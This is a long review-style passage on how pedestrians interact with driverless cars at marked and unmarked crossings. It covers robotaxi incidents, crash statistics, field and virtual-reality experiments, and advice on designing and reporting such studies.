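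Waymo says its sensors had detected the pedestrians and the car had already stopped before the man pushed the stroller in front of it. The main disagreement is whether the car stopped before or after he did this, and the car's recordings should show which happened first.

Four metres could have been a comfortable margin or a narrow one, depending on the car's speed, which neither account gives. If the software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 5 mph stops in about 1.5 metres, while one travelling at 10 mph needs nearly all of the four. The father couldn't have worked this out in the moment, and he was right not to rely on a display for his daughter's safety. He could see the car moving off towards a crosswalk that had a child in it. Waiting at the stop sign until the crosswalk was empty would have been a much clearer signal.

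A person already on the ground can be an even harder case. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian and probably injured them further. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 because of the crash.

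Sometimes a driverless car's sensors can barely detect a pedestrian until it is too late to avoid a collision. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue outside a school in Santa Monica and hurried across the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is investigating. She fell, then walked to the kerb. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's statements that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her and that she had minor injuries.

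She wasn't at a crossing, so no marking could have warned the car or reassured her. But the car might have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped it over the same distance from about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)). A careful human driver might well have gone slower than 17 mph past a queue of parents dropping off children, though many would have gone faster.

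### A real automated car at a Spanish crosswalk

Individual incidents can't show how most people respond to driverless cars. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024) had 32 people walk across a marked crosswalk in front of an automated car, on a one-lane road on the University of Alcalá's campus near Madrid. The car drove itself, with a backup driver at the wheel and a supervisor sitting behind. Participants knew that neither would intervene except in an emergency.

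Each participant stood with her back to the road until a researcher told her to turn and walk towards the crosswalk. The car approached at 30 km/h. In the first trial it did not stop, so that she would take the risk seriously. In the next four trials, run in random order, it braked steadily from 40 or 20 metres away and stopped. In two of these, a light strip on the bumper glowed red while the car cruised and turned green when it began to brake. The researchers had explained the colours beforehand.

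The "aggressive" braking from 20 metres was still mild, at 1.7 m/s². Human drivers in the linked simulators at Leeds braked about twice as hard when they yielded at a three-second gap.

| People who rated their confidence that the car would yield at 6 or 7 out of 7 | No light | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Braking from 40 m | 15 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| Braking from 20 m | 10 of 32 | 17 of 32 |

The light made people more confident whether the car braked early or late, but they crossed sooner only when it braked early, entering the lane while the car was farther away than it had been without the light. Questionnaires alone would not have shown this difference between early and late braking.

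The result also helps to explain why the cyan light in Leeds made no detectable difference at a zebra crossing. Unlike that light, the one at Alcalá came on as soon as the car began to brake, and people knew what it meant. People crossed earlier at a marked crosswalk when the car used it. Timing and explanation therefore seem to matter, though the experiment can't separate their effects.

Izquierdo and colleagues also conclude that early braking led people to cross sooner. This is plausible but less certain, because they measured how far away the car was when someone entered the lane. Four seconds after passing the 40-metre mark, the car would be about 14 metres away if it had started braking there and about 9 metres away if it had started at 20 metres. Someone who set off at the same moment in both cases would appear to have crossed earlier in front of the car that braked early. Comparing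 trials with and without the light avoids this problem, because the braking was the same.

The study tests how people interpret a real vehicle's behavior. It provides little evidence about how well such vehicles judge whether someone wants to cross, because the researchers programmed the car to stop at the crosswalk even if the pedestrian stayed put. It also had no unmarked road for comparison, which the researchers suggest adding as a next step.

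### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues studied 33 local residents, nearly all under 35, on a public road in China where commercial driverless taxis already operate. For 20 minutes, each participant crossed back and forth on a 15-metre zebra crossing without traffic lights, as often as they felt was safe. The traffic included buses, trucks, ordinary cars, passing robotaxis and one robotaxi that the operator Pony AI sent through repeatedly. A roof light showed when a robotaxi was driving itself. The Pony AI car had a safety driver in the front seat who never intervened, but the researchers had told participants that it was fully unmanned.

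Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the session. Chang and colleagues report that trust rose, and rose more among people who were more comfortable dealing with AVs as pedestrians. Each extra point on a seven-point comfort scale was associated with 0.69 points more trust before the session and 0.82 points more after it.

The size of the rise is unclear. The model's term for before and after isn't significant on its own (p = 0.2), but it applies to someone who scores zero on a scale that starts at one, so it doesn't test the average change. The printed coefficient for the combined effect, 0.31 (standard error 0.34), doesn't match the slopes, which differ by only 0.13. Participants rated their comfort with AVs after the session, so a good experience could have raised both scores.

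People who reported more careless crossing in daily life trusted AVs more, as did people who were less inclined to give way to vehicles. These differences didn't change significantly during the session, so the careless participants already trusted AVs more when they arrived. The researchers suggest that these people learned to trust AVs because the cars responded safely to their mistakes. They may have learned this before the session, since they lived near the robotaxis, or people who worry less about traffic may also worry less about driverless cars.

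A drone filmed everyone's movements, but the paper analyses only the questionnaires, so it can't show whether people crossed closer to the robotaxis after 20 minutes than at the start. Participants were also told to cross as many times as possible, which would have complicated that comparison because people get tired or bored.

### How often do they yield?

The Japan Automobile Federation assesses human drivers by counting how many vehicles stop at a crosswalk. The same count would be the obvious measure for driverless cars, but Waymo's safety data don't include it. The company could presumably calculate it, since its cars' sensors track the people around them, though someone would have to decide which people near a kerb had wanted to cross.

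CNN found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos, some involving allegations that Waymos failed to yield to pedestrians (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). San Francisco residents described close calls between Waymos and schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

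That reply is probably correct, but it doesn't show how often the cars fail to stop when they should. Most rides don't involve a pedestrian waiting at an unsignalised crosswalk, and most people who watch a car drive past them don't file a complaint. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of people the cars should have stopped for, which is in neither CNN's records nor the ride count.

Other published observations have the same limitation. Brown and colleagues (2023), cited by Izquierdo and colleagues, studied public videos of driverless cars on real streets and found unclear exchanges with pedestrians, and some passengers who had to apologise for their car. People are more likely to post a video of an awkward encounter than of a smooth one.

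Regulators' records are little help in studying near misses. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found it unclear what Waymo had to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, although the company had voluntarily reported hitting a raccoon and running over a vacuum cleaner. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed. California's new notices of noncompliance could eventually produce a list of failures to yield, but only those that a police officer saw.

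A small independent test would be cheap and could reveal a serious problem, but it couldn't establish high reliability. If 100 robotaxis in a row stop for a tester waiting at crosswalks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take around 3,000 stops in a row.

### What the injury figures measure

The crash data are much better. Waymo compares its record with police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive and for unreported injuries. IIHS studied an earlier period, and its researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

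| | Waymo's own data | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes involving a pedestrian | 7 with an injury | 1 that people might have reported to police |
| Number expected from human drivers | 93 | About 4 |
| Difference | 93% fewer | 76% fewer, but with a margin from 97% fewer to 69% more |

Waymo's figure is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer pedestrians. Seven is a small number, but even if chance doubled it to 14, it would still be 85% below the human benchmark. The IIHS result is consistent with this, though a single crash is weak evidence. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relied on Waymo's mileage data because other companies publish little or none. IIHS also calls for better federal data collection in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

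None of these figures measures yielding at crossings. Waymo includes only crashes involving contact with its vehicle, so the total leaves out cases where a car drives past someone waiting on the kerb or makes her jump back. If the car stops for her and another driver hits it from behind, the total can include that crash, but Teoh and colleagues would not code it as involving a pedestrian. A fleet could therefore have an excellent injury record if it drove past everyone waiting on the kerb but reliably braked for anyone in the road.

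Crash rates also depend on how pedestrians behave. If people are more cautious around driverless cars than around ordinary ones, crashes will fall even if yielding doesn't improve. If people become bolder, the cars will need to brake successfully more often to keep the same crash rate.

### Do residents come to rely less on the marking?

Confidence seems to grow with experience. At Alcalá, 24 of the 32 participants felt more confident about meeting an AV on foot after the trials, seven felt the same and one felt less confident. But five encounters on a campus are not the same as living around these cars, and nobody appears to have followed residents for months to see whether they cross differently at marked and unmarked places.

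What residents learn from robotaxis should depend on how the cars behave away from marked crosswalks. Suppose human drivers stop for half of the people waiting at marked crosswalks and 5% of those at unmarked corners. The markings then raise a pedestrian's chance of getting a stop by 45 percentage points. If robotaxis stop 99% of the time at marked crosswalks and 90% at unmarked corners, the markings add only nine points, and residents would have good reason to rely on them less when a robotaxi is coming. But if robotaxis stop 99% of the time at marked crosswalks and 5% elsewhere, the markings add 94 points and are more informative than they are with human drivers. These percentages are invented because real ones don't exist, but the Denver car did stop where there was no marked crosswalk.

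Residents may also learn to behave differently around driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo's sensors are conspicuous, and the Chinese robotaxis have a roof light, so a regular pedestrian can tell which cars drive themselves. Millard-Ball expects people to exploit driverless cars when they can identify them. The danger is that a habit learned from robotaxis could carry over to the human-driven car in the next lane, particularly at night, when the pedestrian may see only headlights.

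Even after long experience, pedestrians can't rule out rare failures. Someone who crosses in front of two robotaxis a day for a year and sees every one stop will have seen about 730 stops. She could then be 95% sure only that fewer than about one in 240 fails to stop.

Researchers could observe the change as it happens in Denver, where Waymo's cars were driving empty in August 2026 and the company planned to open the service to riders before the end of the year. They could film the same marked and unmarked corners at intervals as the number of robotaxis grows, and record how close each approaching car is when people step out. Human-driven cars at those corners would serve as a comparison, and the footage would show whether people had begun to step out in front of them too.

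## How experiments choose between a marked crossing and an unmarked road

To find out whether the crosswalk stripes, the braking or a light on the vehicle led someone to step out, researchers have to change one of these and keep the others the same. Filming the same corners for a year would show whether people cross differently once driverless cars arrive, but not why. Researchers also have to choose the kind of road the participant stands beside, which affects what the experiment can detect and where its results apply.

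### What researchers have chosen so far

Early virtual-reality experiments were split almost evenly between marked crossings and unmarked roads. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) covered 31 headset studies published between 2010 and 2020. Seventeen used an unmarked road and 15 a marked one, so at least one used both. Only one study included traffic lights, and two included a car park or shared space.

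Zebra crossings may have become less common in AV experiments since then. The recent special issue that Lee and Domeyer edited contains six studies of pedestrians and AVs, and none used a marked crossing without lights. Three studies were set where there was no designated crossing, two were set in shared space, and one was set at traffic lights. If half of all researchers still chose a marked crossing without lights, the chance of finding none in six studies would be only about 2%, but the papers in one journal issue aren't a random sample. Two other papers in the issue included zebra crossings, but both studied human drivers.

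Researchers' reasons for choosing a marked crossing or an unmarked road depend on the country. Tran and colleagues report that some researchers in Germany and the Netherlands chose unmarked roads to keep participants cautious, because drivers there must yield at crosswalks. Where drivers yield less reliably, participants may have to watch the traffic even at a crosswalk.

This makes it risky to pool results from studies of marked crossings and unmarked roads in different countries. If researchers use crosswalks mainly where people don't trust them, the studies of marked crossings will understate the influence crosswalks have in Germany. Comparisons within one experiment avoid this problem.

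Omitting the crosswalk markings doesn't always give the vehicle priority either. Nine of the 31 studies took place at intersections, where pedestrians in the United States may have priority even without markings. Researchers who want the vehicle to have priority should use a stretch of road between intersections and check the law even there, because some countries, such as China, require drivers to give way to someone who is already crossing such a road.

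### What each setting can detect

On an unmarked road, participants have less reason to assume that the vehicle must stop, so they have to rely on its movement and any signal it displays. A change in braking or a new light can therefore affect their decisions more. However, results from such a road may not apply at a zebra crossing, where many people already expect to go first.

At a marked crossing, researchers can test a signal where cities want people to cross, but if nearly everyone crosses in front of the vehicle anyway, a ceiling effect can hide the signal's influence. Suppose 95% of people cross without the signal and 98% cross with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 590 people in each condition, with one trial per person. On an unmarked road where only 50% cross without the signal, the same effect on the odds would raise the share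 to 72%, and about 75 people per condition would be enough.

Experiments on unmarked roads can have ceiling effects too. *Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior* (Holländer, Colley and colleagues, 2019) tested 32 people away from any designated crossing. The AV had a smiling grille, a traffic-light symbol, a waving robot on the windscreen or no active display, and it stopped in half of the trials. Participants made the correct decision 98% of the time, so accuracy was of little use for comparing the displays. Decision times did differ, and were shortest with the traffic-light symbol.

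Decision times were available only for people who stepped into the road, because someone who stays on the kerb gives no sign of when she decided to wait. In a pilot with four people, Holländer and colleagues tried using a beep to signal when participants should decide, but dropped it because the testers found it unnatural. In another experiment that Tran and colleagues reviewed, participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. This method also records people who feel safe at first and then change their minds.

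Researchers can reduce a ceiling effect at a zebra crossing by measuring when people cross instead of whether they cross. Izquierdo and colleagues detected the effect of a light at a real crosswalk this way, although their car stopped in every trial after the first. Shorter time gaps also reduce the ceiling effect, and a small pilot can show whether the share who cross is already close to 100%.

An experiment that includes both a marked crossing and an unmarked road can test whether a signal's effect depends on who has priority. If nearly all pedestrians at one site cross even without the signal, the signal can't raise that percentage much. Researchers should therefore compare effects on the odds of crossing or on starting times, as well as the raw percentages.

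Researchers can also let participants choose where to cross, as Zhang and colleagues did. This is realistic, but researchers then can't isolate the effect of the stripes by comparing people who use the zebra crossing with people who don't. In linked simulators, like the ones Yang and colleagues used, a human driver decides whether to yield, so they don't isolate the pedestrian's response as a scripted AV does.

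### Should the AV fail to yield at a zebra?

To test whether people trust zebra crossings too much, researchers need an AV that sometimes drives past a person waiting at one. A well-designed AV shouldn't do this, and participants who see it happen may stop trusting the crossing or decide the simulation is faulty.

The researchers who used BMW's simulator in three countries never showed a car failing to give way at the zebra crossing, because a car breaking the traffic code might have influenced their other results. Someone who always answered "it will give way" would therefore have scored 100% at the zebra crossing, but only 50% on the plain street and in the car park. A high score at the zebra crossing could mean that people recognised the braking more easily there, or just that they expected every car to stop.

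That design can still show whether a light helps people recognise a yielding AV at a zebra crossing, but not whether the stripes make people expect an AV to stop when it isn't going to, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Madigan and colleagues included an AV that failed to yield at the zebra crossing. They explain that British rules at the time required drivers to give way only once a pedestrian had stepped onto the crossing, and that they wanted to see whether people would rely on the road or on the vehicle. However, the legal explanation covers only participants who waited. The AV pulled away from the junction in the same way when someone was already on the crossing, even though the rules then required it to give way.

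This choice let the Leeds experiment show that stripes lead people to step out even in front of an AV that isn't yielding. The drawback is that participants saw AVs fail to yield in about half of their encounters at the zebra. Madigan and colleagues write that some participants noticed this and hesitated, although the two interviewees who described themselves as hesitant attributed it to how people drive in the UK.

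If the failures made participants more cautious, the experiment underestimated how much a zebra would influence people in a city where AVs reliably stop. The bias was probably small, since participants' starting times didn't change significantly over six encounters with the non-yielding AV. The Leeds design is the better of the two for a question about safety because it provides an estimate of a dangerous mistake, even if it is slightly biased, while the other design provides none.

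Researchers can limit the damage by making failures rare, as at Alcalá, though each participant then provides less data on them. They could also have the participant reach the kerb when the AV is already too close to stop, which gives the AV a lawful excuse for not yielding. But few people would step out then, so researchers would learn little about their trust in the stripes.

Researchers can also end a trial before participants see what the vehicle does. The online experiment in *Investigating Implicit and Explicit Communication of Highly Automated Vehicles in Japan* (Lau, Lee and colleagues, 2024) stopped every video when the vehicle was 11 metres away. At a zebra crossing, this would let researchers record a mistaken prediction without showing an AV driving past the pedestrian. Stopping early works well if participants only answer a question, but not if they walk.

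### Blocks, mixed trials and how often the AV yields

Madigan and colleagues kept the zebra-crossing trials in a separate block to avoid confusing participants. Blocks give people time to notice the stripes and get used to the place. However, people carry what they learn into the next block, so someone who has just seen a dozen AVs fail to yield at a zebra crossing may also be more cautious at a plain kerb.

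Varying which block comes first balances this influence across the group but doesn't remove it. As a check, researchers can compare only the first blocks, which participants complete before seeing the other road. This comparison is less precise because it uses half the data and compares different people.

Mixing trials with and without a crossing spreads any learning evenly across both conditions. But stripes that appear and disappear every half-minute attract attention, and participants may guess what the experiment is about. Several short blocks in alternating order seem a reasonable compromise. Practice trials need to be balanced too. In the Leeds practice session, the AV always came from the oncoming road when there was a zebra crossing and from the right when there wasn't, so people practised only two of the four combinations of direction and crossing.

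The share of trials in which the AV yields also affects what people learn. In the studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, the AV sometimes yielded and sometimes drove on in 22, always yielded in five and never yielded in two. An AV that always yields follows the rules at a zebra, but participants may learn to step out without looking. In the experiment where people held down a button, one vehicle in seven or eight yielded, which is closer to ordinary traffic on an unmarked road.

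Having the AV yield equally often at zebra crossings and on unmarked roads is less realistic than using different rates, but it makes the comparison clearer. If the AV yielded in 95% of the zebra trials and 20% of the unmarked-road trials, participants could learn those rates during the session, and researchers couldn't then separate the influence of the stripes from that learning.

How often the signal is accurate also matters. In Leeds, the light band came on only when the AV was going to yield. Lau and colleagues showed a yielding signal in four of 12 videos, and in two of those the vehicle kept its speed. Participants tended to rely on the light even when it contradicted the vehicle's movement. They might have learned not to rely on it if the videos had shown what happened next.

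### What to tell participants

Reminding participants of the law, as the researchers did in the linked simulators at Leeds, reduces misunderstandings. But it also makes it harder to know how much the stripes would have influenced people relying on their own habits. Unless the reminder is part of the test, it is better to say nothing about priority and ask participants afterwards who they thought should go first.

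Asking participants who had the right of way would also show whether they understood the intended rule. Lau and colleagues meant pedestrians to have the right of way, but their videos were set in a shared space, which has no markings to show this. Some participants may have assumed otherwise.

Researchers also have to decide whether to tell people that the vehicle drives itself. Lee and Domeyer cite Mohammad and colleagues (2024), who observed that studies tend to find that people behave differently towards AVs when they are told about them, but often find no difference when they aren't. Telling people may make them notice something they would otherwise miss, or it may suggest that the researchers expect a difference.

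People don't always believe a car is automated just because the driver's seat is empty. In *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?*, Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2021) used virtual reality to show 20 people cars with an attentive driver, a distracted driver or nobody inside, on a street without a crossing. All 20 noticed the differences, but only 12 felt that they had encountered AVs. Results from such a study are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a missing driver than of how they respond to automation.

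The purpose of the trip can also influence the result. Holländer and colleagues put a banknote in the middle of the virtual road to give participants a reason to step out. A strong incentive produces more crossings, which is useful if few people would otherwise cross but makes a ceiling effect more likely at a zebra crossing.

### Pressing a button or walking across

Participants physically crossed in 23 of the 31 studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues, and indicated a decision without crossing in the other eight. Qi and Menozzi (2023), in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, tested whether the choice of method matters. Twenty-four people in Zurich each met a car 16 times at a virtual pedestrian crossing. In half of the trials, they walked across at the last moment they considered acceptable. In the other half, they stayed at the kerb. They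 stepped forward at the first moment they would have crossed and stepped back at the last moment they would have.

The critical gap, the shortest gap people would accept, was significantly shorter when they only stepped at the kerb instead of walking. Experiments without real walking may therefore make pedestrians look bolder than they are. The effect on stress is unclear because the paper's English summary reports less stress without walking, while its German summary reports more.

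The room was too short for a seven-metre road, so the headset doubled the distance people appeared to walk. At an ordinary pace, they could cross the virtual road in about 2.5 seconds instead of five. This should have encouraged people who walked to accept shorter gaps, but they wanted longer ones, which makes the finding about gaps more convincing.

A button could still work for comparing a zebra with an unmarked road if it makes people bolder by the same amount at both. The results so far don't suggest that it exaggerates the effect of the stripes, which was smaller in the Delft videos, where people used a button, than in the Leeds simulator, where they walked. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether the button changes the effect.

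Having participants walk also causes problems when the AV doesn't yield. In a pilot by Qi and Menozzi, six of seven volunteers found virtual collisions scary, and four tried to dodge so abruptly that they might have hit a wall or the experimenter. The researchers then made the car disappear just before it reached anyone. This protects participants, but those who see the car disappear learn that it can't hit them.

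Tran and colleagues cite evidence that people in virtual reality take more risks, overestimate vehicles' speed and accept shorter times before a vehicle arrives. When researchers compare marked crossings with unmarked roads, errors that are the same at both partly cancel out, but errors that affect only one are more serious. For example, participants may think it normal for an AV to drive past a plain kerb but assume an AV that ignores a zebra crossing has a software fault. A general questionnaire about realism could miss this, so researchers should ask separately about each road whether a real AV would behave that way.

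### Matching scenes between countries

The same picture can represent different rules in different countries, so researchers have to decide whether to match the picture, the law or how often people expect drivers to stop. They usually can't match all three.

At marked crossings, researchers could keep the law the same across jurisdictions by starting each trial with the participant one step onto the stripes. Drivers in Britain, California, Germany, Japan and China must all give way to a pedestrian in that position. But the experiment would then measure whether participants continue, rather than whether they are willing to leave the kerb. This wouldn't work on unmarked roads, because stepping out gives a pedestrian priority in China but not in Germany.

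Lau and colleagues repeated a German experiment in Japan. Native speakers translated the questionnaire, and the researchers moved the traffic to the left side of the road to avoid confusing participants about where to look. They also excluded 29 of 128 participants, who had answered no to at least one of four questions about whether they had seen the vehicles and the light clearly and noticed changes in the vehicles' behaviour. Excluding people who overlook a light can make it seem more effective than it would be on a street, and can hide a difference between countries if more people overlook it in one of them.

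### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to know whether a light on a yielding AV helps people more on an unmarked road than at a zebra crossing. They could test both types of road, with and without the light, and with an AV that yields or drives on, which makes eight combinations.

| Road | Signal | Trials in which the AV yields | Trials in which it drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | No light | 8 | 4 |
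| Zebra crossing | Light | 8 | 4 |
| Unmarked road | No light | 8 | 4 |
| Unmarked road | Light | 8 | 4 |

Each person would do 48 trials, slightly fewer than in the half-hour session at Leeds. The AV would yield in two-thirds of them, which provides more data for the main question and makes failures to yield at the zebra less frequent. The trials would be split into four blocks of 12, with one type of road per block. Half the participants would have the order zebra, unmarked, unmarked, zebra, and the other half would have unmarked, zebra, zebra, unmarked. Within a block, the other conditions would come in random order.

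The AV would approach on a single lane at 30 km/h. When yielding, it would start to brake 32.5 metres from the participant and stop 2.5 metres short, as the car did in the experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues. Its light would always signal correctly, glowing steadily while the AV drove and pulsing from the moment it began to brake. The researchers would explain both states beforehand. The AV would wait until the participant had crossed, so every starting time in the yielding trials would come from someone who crossed in front of it.

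The main result would be an interaction, meaning the difference between the light's effect on the two roads:

(time saved by the light on the unmarked road) − (time saved by the light at the zebra)

The Leeds experiment provides a starting point for the sample size. There, the light brought crossings forward by about 1.2 seconds without a zebra and hardly at all with one. From the test result that Madigan and colleagues report for this interaction (F = 6.66, with 36 degrees of freedom), the difference varied between people with a standard deviation (SD) of roughly 2.8 seconds. First estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too large, so it is safer to assume a true difference of 0.8 seconds. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is approximately

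n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ difference)² = 7.84 × (2.8 ÷ 0.8)² = 96

The researchers could aim for 100 complete sets of data and recruit about 110 people, since equipment fails and some participants drop out. Assuming an effect of the full 1.2 seconds would reduce the number to 43, but the experiment could then easily miss a smaller effect. These figures apply only to the yielding trials. Testing whether the interaction changes when the AV drives on would take at least twice as many people.

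| Result in the yielding trials | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The light helps only on the unmarked road | Signals may matter most when priority is unclear, unless people at the zebra already set off so early that the light could not help |
| It helps about equally on both | Results from unmarked roads probably apply at zebras too |
| It helps mainly at the zebra | People may use the light to confirm that the AV will respect their priority |
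| It helps on neither | This light adds little to braking that people can already see |

With 100 people, the margin of error for the difference between the two roads would be about 0.55 seconds either way, so an estimate near zero would rule out a difference as large as the one in Leeds, but not a small one.

The trials in which the AV drives on would test safety. If more people step out in front of it at the zebra crossing than on the unmarked road, the stripes are leading some of them to ignore its steady speed. If fewer people step out when the AV shows the steady light, the light is helping them notice that the AV isn't yielding. If more do, people are probably taking any light as permission to cross, and the design should change before anyone tries it on a street.

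### What a paper should report

Other researchers need details of the road and the vehicle to repeat an experiment or compare its results. Tran and colleagues found that 18 of 31 studies didn't report the width of the street, and 18 didn't specify how the vehicle drove. Printed figures can also be wrong. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues give their car's deceleration as 8.3 metres per second, which is its starting speed of 30 km/h. Stopping from that speed over 30 metres requires a deceleration of only about 1.2 metres per second squared.

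A paper on crossing decisions should include:

- a picture from the participant's position, with the markings, the number and width of the lanes, and any nearby intersection
- who had priority by law when the trial began, who participants thought had it, and how often they expected local drivers to stop
- the exact instructions about priority, automation and the meaning of any signal
- the vehicle's speed and position throughout each type of trial, preferably as a data file
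- the number and order of trials, how often the AV yielded on each type of road, and how often its signal was accurate
- the event from which the researchers measured starting times, and the share of people who crossed before the vehicle
- the signal's effect on each type of road, and the difference between those effects with its margin of error
- how many people believed that the vehicle drove itself, and how many the researchers excluded and why
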